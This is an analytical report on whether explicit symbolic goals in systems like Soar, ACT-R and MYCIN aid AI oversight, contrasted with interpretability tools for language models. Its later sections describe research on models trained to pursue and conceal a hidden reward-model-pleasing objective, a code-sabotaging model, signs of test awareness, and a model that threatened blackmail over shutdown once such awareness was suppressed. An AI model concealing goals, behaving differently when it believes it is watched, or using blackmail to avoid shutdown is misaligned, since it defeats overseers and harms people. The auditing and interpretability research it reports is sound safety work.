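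The 2019 model leaves out ACT-R's learned values for utility and activation. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the checker considers every matching rule and every matching memory. If none of those choices leads to a dead end, no set of utilities can produce one by favouring some matching rules over others. The model's assumption of perfect memory is a bigger gap, because the checker would miss a dead end that occurs only when ACT-R fails to retrieve a stored fact. Langenfeld and colleagues describe a small change that would add occasional forgetting.

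The solver can also handle some numerical parameters. The 2018 study used a simplified activation formula and used the solver to search for a decay rate and a retrieval threshold that would let the model finish processing one statement before the next appeared.

All of this depends on the formal model behaving like the original. In *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*, Gall and Frühwirth (2017) translated ACT-R models into constraint handling rules, a language with existing analysis tools, and proved that the translation neither adds nor loses behaviour. However, their proof compares the translation with an abstract version of ACT-R that omits timing, the learned numbers and the way ACT-R chooses between matching rules.

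### Checking a Soar copilot

The air-taxi copilot is the most developed case in Soar. In one scenario, tall buildings make the aircraft's GPS unreliable. The agent compares the GPS position with those from a laser sensor and an inertial sensor, warns the pilot, and lets the pilot decide whether to stop using the GPS. In the other, a damaged vehicle is blocking the landing pad, so the pilot aborts the landing and the agent suggests alternatives.

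Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote software that translates the agent's Soar rules into the language of nuXmv, a model checker. They ran 50 queries, 24 on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing. With one query, they checked whether the agent could ever change sensors before a sensor was faulty and the pilot had agreed, and nuXmv proved that it could not. They also modelled the pilot and the agent as a team and proved properties of the pair, assuming each meets its own requirements.

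This work, together with simulation, found nine errors. Five were in the agent's design, two were in the translation and two were in the requirements. One of the design errors was that the agent could recommend switching to another sensor without checking that the new sensor was reliable.

The translation errors are the most instructive for an overseer. Soar doesn't require programmers to declare whether a variable is a whole number, a decimal or a name, but nuXmv does. One wrong declaration caused nuXmv to prove every property that should have failed. The team caught the error during verification, but an overseer who saw only a list of successful proofs would have had no reason to suspect it.

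The translator also simplifies how Soar selects operators. It gives an operator either priority or no priority, which loses most of the distinctions in Soar's preferences. That may be adequate for a copilot that follows checklists, but if an agent's behaviour depends on the finer rankings, the proof might not apply to the agent running in the aircraft.

Some of the proofs also need assumptions about the aircraft. Without a template that linked throttle to altitude, nuXmv produced counterexamples in which the aircraft never left the ground at full throttle.

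The 2026 work on the Common Model by Ganeriwala and colleagues is much weaker evidence, because they translated three toy models by hand, ran no automated verification, and left out chunking and ACT-R's random retrieval. They say the ACT-R version of the water-jug puzzle may loop, which is the kind of fault a termination check is meant to find. They plan to write a compiler that would turn one description of a model into Soar code, ACT-R code and input for nuXmv. If it worked, nobody would need to translate models by hand, but people would have to trust the compiler.

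### Checking an agent that learns

Learning is an obvious problem for this view, because a proof about a system's rules may not hold once learning has changed them. Researchers have tried a few ways around this.

In *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation*, Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues also verified the rules their agent learned. The agent, built in Soar, flies a cargo drone that has lost its radio link. Over lightly populated ground, two of its instructions conflict, because one requires a one-minute wait before turning back and the other requires eight. During repeated flights, the agent added timers of two and four minutes and learned, through chunking, a rule for choosing the two-minute timer over the four-minute one.

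They translated the agent into the input language of Uppaal, another model checker, and verified five requirements about lost links. They added a sixth, that learned rules must resolve any tie between operators. The slower half of that check took about 21 seconds on average. So a Soar agent that uses chunking can still be formally verified. The sixth requirement is weak, though, because an agent could satisfy it by resolving every tie badly.

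The learned rule refers only to timer lengths, yet they say the preference was "not actually related to the length of the timer". They think the agent had learned to check the ground below more often. A person reading only the rule would not see that.

Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues, in *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, propose a stricter arrangement in which one copy of the agent learns offline and the working copy receives the new rules only after engineers verify them. This seems to me the best way to defend the view against the problem of learning. But the working agent cannot adapt on the spot, and the approach relies on someone having specified the right properties to verify.

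Ganeriwala and colleagues used both proof and testing on the learning version of the copilot. Their formal model covers the exchange of alerts and replies between agent and pilot, but not how a reply changes the likelihood of future alerts. They tested that learning in simulation, with a scripted pilot. When they modelled a pilot who doesn't respond, the checker found a two-step case in which an unreliable sensor stays in use although a reliable one is available.

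Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the team proved each requirement again after adding the learning function. Ganeriwala and colleagues report that a separate 2025 project extended the automatic translation into nuXmv to cover Soar's reinforcement learning as well as its rules. Proofs like these can show that the copilot stays within its limits whatever it learns, but not that it learns what the pilot wants.

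The copilot's display helps somewhat with that because it shows the pilot the learned scores. In one example, the score for warning about small errors in the inertial sensor is 0.95, which means the agent is confident the pilot wants those warnings. This matches neither the published table of pilot preferences, which lists no warnings for that sensor at either intermediate level, nor the scripted pilot in the training trials, who wanted warnings only for larger errors. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as a different training run, but a reader can at least notice it and ask about it.

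### How the view does on the five tests

Hand-written goals, beliefs and rules are clearly readable, but reading them is a poor way to find mistakes, as the spatial reasoning model and the copilot both showed.

Explicit goals and beliefs also meet the operative criterion, which requires that they drive the system's behaviour, and the evidence is best for this one. Debrief tested which features of a situation changed a decision, and the belief-desire-intention proofs show that an agent's choices are tied to its beliefs in every run of the model. The drone's timer rule is a weaker example, since its symbols drive behaviour without revealing the reason for it.

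An overseer who reads only the symbols gets an incomplete account of what drives the agent's behavior, because learned numerical values and random choices also affect what it does. Model checking can partly make up for this by considering every choice those values might lead to. The overseer then learns what the agent will never do, but not which of the permitted actions it will take next.

The oversight advantage is only partly durable. Learned rules can go through the same checks as hand-written ones, provided that someone runs the checks again before the agent uses them. The advantage does not last if the agent learns while it works and nobody checks what it learns.

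Engineers can edit single rules in a cognitive architecture, though there is some doubt about what an edit leaves behind in learned rules. In the studies, engineers found and described local faults, but the studies didn't compare the effort with that of correcting a learned model that does the same job.

That missing comparison is the main weakness in the conclusion. A copilot for two scenarios and a 40-rule model of a reasoning puzzle are small systems, and people wrote nearly all of their rules. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Patrick Mineault and colleagues of how neuroscience might make AI safer, includes a chapter on cognitive architectures as a possible route to safer systems, but describes the existing ones as narrow and hand-built. The case that explicit goals and beliefs make oversight easier is therefore fairly strong for small agents, but nobody has yet built a symbolic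 system with the range of a current language model for an overseer to inspect.

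## The view that readable labels mislead and readability fades

AI researchers have raised three problems that small, hand-written examples tend to hide. An English name in a program may describe what the programmer hoped it would do instead of what it does. A program's priorities may depend on how its rules are arranged, with no symbol naming those priorities. And rules that are easy to read one at a time may become hard to understand once there are thousands of them, or once the program writes its own. The replies to these objections vary in strength.

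### What a name tells the reader

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) accused his fellow AI researchers of fooling themselves with the names they used in their programs. He called these names "wishful mnemonics", which the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains as identifiers that describe what you would like the program to do. Calling a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" does not show that the program understands anything. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it performs some part of understanding.

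He applied the same test to stored knowledge. Programs of the time recorded facts such as "happiness is a state of mind" as a link between two named nodes, with nothing inside either node except its name. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the computer treats the link the same way, but the recorded fact becomes "happiness is a G1073", which looks much less impressive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, took this further in *Truly Part Of You* (2007). If every name becomes a random token, the fact reads G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody can tell whether it is about happiness, apples or hamburgers. "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back," he wrote. He also worried about where a program's knowledge comes from. A program that only stores "seven plus six is thirteen" cannot recover that fact if someone deletes it, while a program that can add will work it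 out again. Yudkowsky thought it dangerous to tell an AI facts that it could not learn for itself, because those facts would lack the links to perception and action that give them meaning.

A name can mislead because it has no effect at all, or because its effect differs from what the name suggests. A small example separates the two. Suppose a warehouse robot has these entries in working memory:

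```
S1   goal       keep-people-safe
S1   order      O7
O7   item       crate-12
O7   deliver    bay-3
S1   person     P1
P1   distance   2
```

It also has three rules:

- If there is an order and the robot is not carrying the item, propose fetching it.
- If the robot is carrying the item, propose driving to the delivery bay.
- If anything solid is within half a metre, reject driving forward.

An inspector who prints the robot's working memory finds a reassuring goal in the first line, but no rule checks for that goal, so renaming it G2 or deleting it would not change the robot's behaviour. The robot stops half a metre from a person, as it would from a pillar. Judged by its behaviour, its goal is to deliver crates without hitting anything.

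The best reply is that a rule system makes this fault easy to catch. The conditions of a rule have a fixed format, so a computer can list every rule that tests a given entry, and Soar has a command that searches its rules this way. The list for "keep-people-safe" would be empty, so the inspector would know within seconds that the goal did nothing, without understanding any of the rules.

A few rules complicate the search because they match entries whatever their names are, such as the rules in the water-jug problem that copy the current state for looking ahead. One of these could copy "keep-people-safe" into a substate where, again, nothing uses it. A thorough check would therefore follow the chain from the entry to the rules that could match it, then to whatever those rules create, until it reached a preference between operators or a command to the motors. If no chain gets that far, the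 entry has no influence through the rules. If one does, the entry could matter, but the right circumstances may never arise. In ACT-R, an entry that no rule tests can still affect which memories the model retrieves, because the contents of its buffers raise the activation of related memories.

Suppose an engineer adds a fourth rule that rejects driving forward when the goal is "keep-people-safe" and a person is within one metre. The goal now affects what the robot does, and the search will find the new rule. But the goal only stops the robot a metre short of people. The robot could still drop a crate on someone or park in front of a fire exit. McDermott's test is more useful here than the search. An inspector who covers up the name and describes the entry from the rules alone would probably call it "stop-near-people", and could then compare that with the original label.

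Even that description relies on the word "person", and what counts as a person depends on the robot's camera software. If the software misses people who are crouching, the entry for them never appears and the new rule never fires. Searching the rules would not reveal this. Someone would have to test the robot with people in different positions. (Hybrids in which a neural network supplies the symbols can have the same fault.)

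Yudkowsky's worry about deleted knowledge suggests also checking whether the system would regain an item after someone deleted it. The sensor will supply "distance 2" again at the next reading, but nothing will restore "keep-people-safe". The goal can still be useful, since people often have good reasons to give a machine goals that it would not develop by itself. But its whole meaning has to come from the rules that use it, so the inspector has to examine those rules.

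### Priorities that no symbol names

MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics. Its labels were accurate enough, and almost all of them had a function in the program. When MYCIN asked a doctor a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and later tried to use its rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he reports that the explanations helped students surprisingly little.

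In one consultation, MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weak defences against infection. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN displays the reply that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. After a second WHY, the reply is that this will help determine whether the patient has received steroids. A third leads to Rule 543, under which steroids are evidence that certain bacteria are causing the patient's meningitis. Each reply accurately describes what the program is doing, but the doctor can't find out why MYCIN determined whether the patient had meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial, or why it checks for alcoholism before steroids.

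The answers depend on the order of things. Rule 535, which deals with alcoholism, has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is some evidence for two particular bacteria. The conditions look alike but serve different purposes. MYCIN worked through them from top to bottom, so the first three lead it from a general diagnosis to a more specific one. The fourth keeps MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, on the assumption that children are not. Only the fifth is medical evidence for these bacteria in particular. Rearranging the conditions would change the consultation, even though their order makes no logical difference.

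The order of the rules mattered too. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. There was no medical reason for considering alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543), though a student might have looked for one.

To find MYCIN's overall plan, Clancey drew its goals as a tree and worked out the order in which the program settled them. It first decided whether there was an infection, then what kind, and so on down to individual bacteria. This is a sensible way to make a diagnosis, but nobody had written it down as a strategy. Clancey describes this knowledge as "procedurally embedded in the rules" in the abstract of *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the technical-report version of the same work. The knowledge base also didn't state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

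The reasons behind the rules were also missing. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls being puzzled by a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The rule exists because the drug collects in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule, for example if the infection might kill the child. MYCIN contained only the prohibition, though its developers had not necessarily withheld the reason, because physicians often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were right.

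One reply is that MYCIN's designers could have made the strategy explicit, as Clancey later did. He and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which had a labelled hierarchy of diseases and separate strategic rules, such as one to pursue unusual causes if there are any. This supports the use of explicit symbols, since they fixed the problem of a hidden strategy by writing it down. But doing so took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the original rules, because the full text of the rules, though available throughout, wasn't enough.

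Writing everything down also has drawbacks. Clancey later gave the example of the strategy of asking a general question before a specific one. To replace it with the exact conditions under which it makes sense, a programmer would have to record how rare each finding is, and the program would need to be told whether the doctor was in a hurry. The new version might also fail to apply in cases where the simple strategy would have helped.

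Not all of this applies to Soar, where the order of rules and the order of conditions within a rule can't hide anything as they did in MYCIN. Soar's matching rules fire in parallel, so their numbering doesn't matter, and the order of a rule's conditions affects only how fast Soar can match it.

Priorities can still emerge from a combination of rules. Suppose one of the warehouse robot's rules ranks delivering above recharging, and another ranks recharging above helping someone who has fallen. When rules propose all three operators, Soar removes recharging and helping, because each is worse than another candidate, and the robot delivers. When the battery is full, no rule proposes recharging. No rule ranks delivering against helping, so the two tie, and what happens next depends on the rules for resolving ties. Whether the robot puts deliveries ahead of a fallen person could therefore depend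 on its battery, although no entry or rule states this policy.

An engineer could work this out from the two rules, and a model checker could find it if someone thought to specify the right property. The objection shows that an overseer can read every goal in Soar's working memory and trace every decision correctly without knowing what the agent puts first, but it doesn't show that those priorities are impossible to discover.

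### Rules that a program writes for itself

Learning adds rules that nobody wrote. Chunking normally reduces the number of steps Soar needs, but some of the rules it produces take so long to match that the whole program slows down. In *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) measured this on eight tasks, four of which are shown here.

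| Task | Rules learned | Reduction in actions | Effect on total matching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6-fold | 10.3 times faster |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1-fold | 5.2 times faster |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5-fold | 1.2 times slower |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6-fold | 4 times slower |

In the magic-square task, each action took about 25 times as long after Soar had learned only five rules. In the grid task, the program has to find a path between two points. Kim and Rosenbloom (1993) explain that an agent with good control knowledge can go fairly directly to a solution. The rule it learns leaves out that control knowledge, which makes the rule more general but still correct. But to check whether the rule applies, Soar may have to search every path of the same length.

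An overseer who needs to predict a system's behaviour could read such a rule, agree that it was correct, and still not realise that it would make the robot too slow to stop in time.

The study by Tambe and colleagues is weaker evidence that learned rules are hard to read, because it measured the computer's effort, not a person's. Some of the rules were long. Those for the eight puzzle averaged 34 conditions, and some in another Soar program had more than 100. But length explained little of the computer's effort. The rules that took a lot of computation averaged about 23 conditions, and those that took little averaged about 18. Most of the computation came from entries that allowed several values at once, which multiplied the combinations Soar had to try.

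One good reply is that only four of the several dozen tasks in Soar's history up to that point had the problem. Tambe and colleagues also proposed preventing it by restricting how programmers could represent a task, so that matching effort would grow only in proportion to the length of a rule. Choosing better entries could also shorten the rules. When the eight-puzzle program recorded whether each tile was already in place, the average number of conditions fell from 34 to 22. The readability of a learned rule therefore depends partly on the vocabulary that people gave the program beforehand.

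Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) studied learning over a much longer run. Their program, Dispatcher-Soar, worked out how to get messages to the right people in an imaginary organisation of 61. It started with 1,819 hand-written rules and learned another 10,112 while solving 200 problems. Later problems generally took fewer decisions, and the effort of matching rules did not grow.

The researchers did not know why it had not grown. Earlier results had led them to expect a steep increase, and they tested and rejected several explanations. Although they could read every rule, they had to study the system by experiment, much as they would have studied an animal or a neural network. The rules were still of some use for understanding the system. The researchers could sort the rules by purpose, for instance, and found that 38 per cent were memorised answers from a database, which an overseer might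 reasonably skip.

Some of the visible reasoning also disappeared during the run. Dispatcher-Soar divided its work among about twenty "problem spaces", each handling one kind of subgoal. As the program learned, some of these fell out of use because a learned rule always supplied the answer first. One became inactive during the first problem, another during problem 19, and the one for finding paths during problem 164. Many others showed no sign of this. An overseer would therefore have had less deliberation to watch in the areas where the program had practised most.

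A person who spent one minute on each learned rule would need about 168 hours, or four working weeks, to read them all. The whole run took roughly 27 hours of processor time, judging by the speeds that Doorenbos and colleagues report. A modern computer would finish the run much sooner, but the person would be no faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, later raised a similar question about a system with 100,000 rules. Software could do some of the reviewing, but several of the formal checks on Soar and ACT-R so far have left out learning.

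### XCON's upkeep

Rules can become hard to manage even when the program doesn't learn. XCON is the best-documented case. It began as R1, the Digital Equipment Corporation's expert system for configuring computers, and was a commercial success. A university teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, reports that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving about $25 million a year.

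Polit, writing from inside Digital, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that XCON had about 750 rules when it arrived from Carnegie Mellon University in 1980 and 2,500 a few years later. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) says it then reached 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or about twelve every working day. Soloway and colleagues considered its performance satisfactory, but it was becoming increasingly difficult to change, so Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, to rewrite it. By 1992, Doorenbos and colleagues described it as the only rule system they knew of, besides their own, with more than 10,000 rules.

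XCON gave the right answers while its maintainers were finding it harder and harder to edit, so an overseer who judged it by its output would have seen nothing wrong.

Digital also found that its engineers could not understand the rules just by reading them. The first maintenance team needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. Digital later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship for future maintainers of such systems. This fits Clancey's conclusion, reached by 1993, that a "glass box" is a relation between a design and the practices of a community, not a property of the notation. A set of rules may be readable to the people who maintain it every day but to almost nobody else.

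Frequent changes can also alter what the labels mean. In MYCIN, the word "significant" came to cover both evidence of an infection and cultures free of contamination, because people kept attaching new rules to it. Each addition worked, so nobody had to ask what the word now meant. Clancey at first thought better-designed notation could prevent this, but he later came to see it as inherent in how representations change.

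XCON doesn't prove that thousands of rules are always unmanageable, because Digital's products kept changing and any program that did this job would have needed constant revision. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues faced a similar rate of change for some products at the telephone company AT&T, as they describe in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993). They had seen XCON's difficulties, including that its product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain. Their system, PROSE, stored facts about products as formal descriptions, which the software checked for contradictions. They report that product experts could easily understand the descriptions with a little help.

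Others blamed the older rule languages. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* describes a production system that groups rules by function and replaces hidden methods of choosing between rules with explicit control. Its designers say this makes the rules more predictable. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's designers similarly acknowledge that they lost some expressive power by putting all of the system's knowledge into rules and tables.

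These replies make it plausible that good organisation can keep a large symbolic system readable for longer. But the evidence for PROSE comes from its own developers, and describing telephone equipment is easier than describing what an agent will do. A product description also doesn't change its own contents through experience.

### OpenCog's goal nodes

Ben Goertzel and Stuart Armstrong discussed the same problem in OpenCog, an open-source project Goertzel led to build a system that would become generally intelligent. Goertzel expected the system to acquire its values partly through contact with people. Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thought this left too much to human interpretation, because people would probably see human feelings in the system that weren't there. He asked Goertzel to describe how it would come to "love" people without using that word or a synonym, which is close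 to McDermott's test. He also asked which parts of OpenCog would favour friendly behaviour over the other three kinds he had listed.

Goertzel replied that his team was too busy building the system to formalise such arguments, but he gave a rough answer. OpenCog had explicit goal nodes, and probabilistic links connected them to combinations of situations and actions. A person could therefore look at the links the system was using to choose its actions. He accepted that in a complex OpenCog it might be hard to understand what all the links meant. He suggested checking them while the system was young and doing simple things, then making sure as it matured that it was not drifting towards the unfriendly kinds.

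This position is more careful than claiming that explicit goals are transparent. It holds that a system is most readable early on, and that the overseer should use that readability while it lasts. Its weak point is the later monitoring, because noticing drift requires comparing the mature system with the young one, and by then the links may be too complicated to interpret. Checking the young system is also less informative if the worrying behaviour requires abilities it doesn't have yet. Goertzel was describing a plan, so the exchange provides no evidence about how well it would have worked.

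### Symbols, size and change

MYCIN is a counterexample to the idea that systems are readable because they are small and unchanging rather than because they use symbols. Clancey's work concentrated on its rules for meningitis, only 40 of which dealt with diagnosing bacterial meningitis. People had written all of these rules, but he still needed their help to understand them.

Symbols do seem to help a computer check a program for the overseer. A search for rules that test "keep-people-safe" works as well on 10,000 rules as on three, and nobody has to understand the whole program to use the answer. People's understanding seems to depend much less on symbols than on the program's size and organisation, their training, and how quickly the rules change. This would explain why people who look at small examples and people who have maintained large systems have such different impressions of symbolic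 AI. But it is an inference from a handful of projects, most of which were not designed to answer the question.

Researchers could test this directly by building a symbolic system and a learned model that do the same job about equally well. People who hadn't built either would then try to predict what each system would do in new situations, find a planted fault, and make a specified change without side effects. The researchers would repeat the test with larger versions, and again after the systems had learned from experience. If symbols themselves make a system easier to understand, people should keep doing better with the symbolic system as both grow. Their advantage should shrink towards nothing if it came mainly from the system being small.

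The symbolic system should also come in a version with random tokens in place of its English names. Comparing people's results on the two versions would show how much of their success depended on the names and how much on the structure of the rules and the tools for searching them. A third version with plausible but wrong names would show how often people notice the errors. McDermott would presumably have expected them to miss many.

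Some of the material for such a study has existed for decades. Dispatcher-Soar had 1,819 rules before its 200 problems and 11,931 after them, so the same agent could be compared at both sizes. Soloway and colleagues compared XCON with its planned rewrite, which organised the rules for the same job differently, to assess how much easier the new version might be to maintain. Both versions were symbolic, so the comparison could test the benefit of better organisation but not the benefit of using symbols.

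## How much of a learned model's goals and beliefs can be read today

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and nothing in it corresponds to a line such as "S1 goal keep-people-safe". Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers it uses to compute further numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. The weights are roughly like Soar's rules, since they stay the same from one conversation to the next, and the activations are roughly like its working memory, since they change with every word.

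A learned model's weights have no names because nobody writes them by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that developers specify "how models learn, but not what they learn". If training gives a model a goal, that goal is spread over weights whose values happened to improve the model's answers, and nobody writes it down at any point.

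Looking at single neurons doesn't help much either, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. For example, a toy network with two neurons could represent a crate as (1, 0), a person as (−0.5, 0.87) and a door as (−0.5, −0.87). A reading of −0.5 on the first neuron could then mean a person or a door. To tell which, an overseer would have to look at both neurons and know what each pattern stands for, and nobody has that mapping for a language model.

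### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from examples they have already labelled. In the toy network, a probe for "person" could multiply the first neuron's activation by −0.5 and the second's by 0.87, then add the results. The total is about 1 for a person and −0.5 for a crate or a door. Probes take little compute to train. Barez and colleagues describe many findings from 2016 to 2019, when researchers used probes to look for features such as grammatical categories and sentence length.

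A researcher using a probe has to guess in advance what to look for, and the probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. The network may never use it, just as a Soar agent may have an entry in working memory that no rule tests.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that needs no labelled examples. It learns a long list of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Given (−0.5, 0.87), a good one would assign strength 1 to a single feature and zero to the others. A person or another model then reads the passages that activate the feature most and labels it. The label is still a guess, but it is chosen after looking at the evidence, whereas McDermott complained about names chosen beforehand.

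Circuit tracing follows how features cause an output. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, in three steps:

1. They trained a replacement for part of the network, in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons.
2. For one prompt at a time, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the next word, then dropped the weak connections. They call the result an attribution graph.
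3. They suppressed or added features in the original model to check whether it behaved as the graph predicted.

In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step is about as clear as a subgoal in Soar, even though the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route was only part of the explanation.

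Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their graphs don't show how the network decides which earlier words to draw on, and they include "error nodes" for whatever the features failed to reproduce. A Soar trace, by contrast, can list every rule that fired.

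### Looking for a planted objective

These methods are easier to judge on a model whose goal is already known. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

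The model also began acting on biases outside that group of 47. For example, it ended a poem with a verse about the poem itself. This suggests it had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without being told its objective, and three of them found it. This is a good result for auditing but weaker evidence that people can read goals from a network. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented study. An ordinary model's training data may contain no such document.

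Lindsey and colleagues later looked inside the same model and found a feature for the reward-model biases. It was active in all of a set of 100 short chat prompts, whatever their topic, but in only one of them without the chat formatting. Suppressing it and several related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. After a question about law schools, it also cut the share of samples in which the model told users to call the emergency services from 42 to 6 per cent, and the share in which it told them to vote from 56 to 0 per cent.

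The researchers found a readable internal state that drove behaviour across several topics. But they already knew the objective, and they had trained their features on text that included the invented documents.

### What the 2026 methods add

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit without those advantages. Their method, the natural language autoencoder, uses two language models. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both models for rebuilding the activation accurately. The team trained the autoencoder on generic text and gave it to an automated auditor.

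Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of this work, reports that the auditor, using the new method without access to the training data, found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Without the method it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is progress, but the auditor still failed in at least 85 per cent of runs. The results also depended on which layer of the network the method was trained on. Versions trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

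The explanations can also be wrong. Some quote phrases that do not appear in the text the model was reading, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them in other ways. In one test, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this.

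An overseer would especially want to know whether a model believes it is being tested. Researchers found signs of this belief in the explanations for 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and for less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Nobody can check such a belief directly, but the signs became less common or stayed level when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic.

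The closest thing yet to a printout of working memory is the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic published in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains the method. Leaving out a scaling step, the calculation is:

scores = W × J × h

Here h is an activation, J is a table of numbers estimating how a change in h would affect the model's final activations, and W is the model's own table for converting final activations into scores for words. The researchers averaged J over a thousand prompts, so it measures what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words.

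Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tests in several ways whether these words affect Claude's answers. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the readout before it answers 8. When the researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for "ant", it answered 6. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so all four depended on the same internal state.

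The readout also contained signs of planted goals. For the model trained to please reward models, it included "reward" and "bias". For another model, trained to write sabotaged code, it included "secretly" and "fraud" on ordinary coding requests, and these words did not appear for an unmodified model.

In a different test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail, but the readout included the words "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. An overseer who saw only the original behaviour would have missed how much that behaviour depended on a belief about the test.

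A list of words still conveys less than Soar's working memory. An entry such as "J1 contents 5" connects a thing, a relation and a value, whereas the word "fraud" doesn't show who is deceiving whom. The basic lens can also detect only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary. *PRISM (2026)* addresses a related problem by turning activations into a list of the instructions a model is following, and it recovers substantially more of them than earlier methods.

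The lens also covers only a few dozen concepts at a time, which account for less than a tenth of the network's activity. When researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue. Much as with chunking in Soar, a well-practised skill can bypass the part of the system that an observer is inspecting.

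### Does reading the activations beat asking questions?

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An automated investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. This rose to 58 per cent with the best tool, which used another language model to write varied openings for the target model to continue.

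Tools that read or alter activations helped with some models, raising average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with no tool. In one case, sparse autoencoders raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but two of the prompting tools reached 15.

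The biggest gains therefore came from methods that don't depend on how the model is built, so they provide no oversight leverage in this report's sense. The study predates both natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens. Its investigator was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often failed to follow up useful evidence, so a better investigator might get more out of the same readings.

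*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models (2026)* reports a much cleaner result. Researchers planted three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in models from two families. In all six runs, the feature for the planted objective ranked first. But the ranking compared prompts that triggered the behaviour with prompts that did not, so an auditor would need to know roughly which prompts trigger it.

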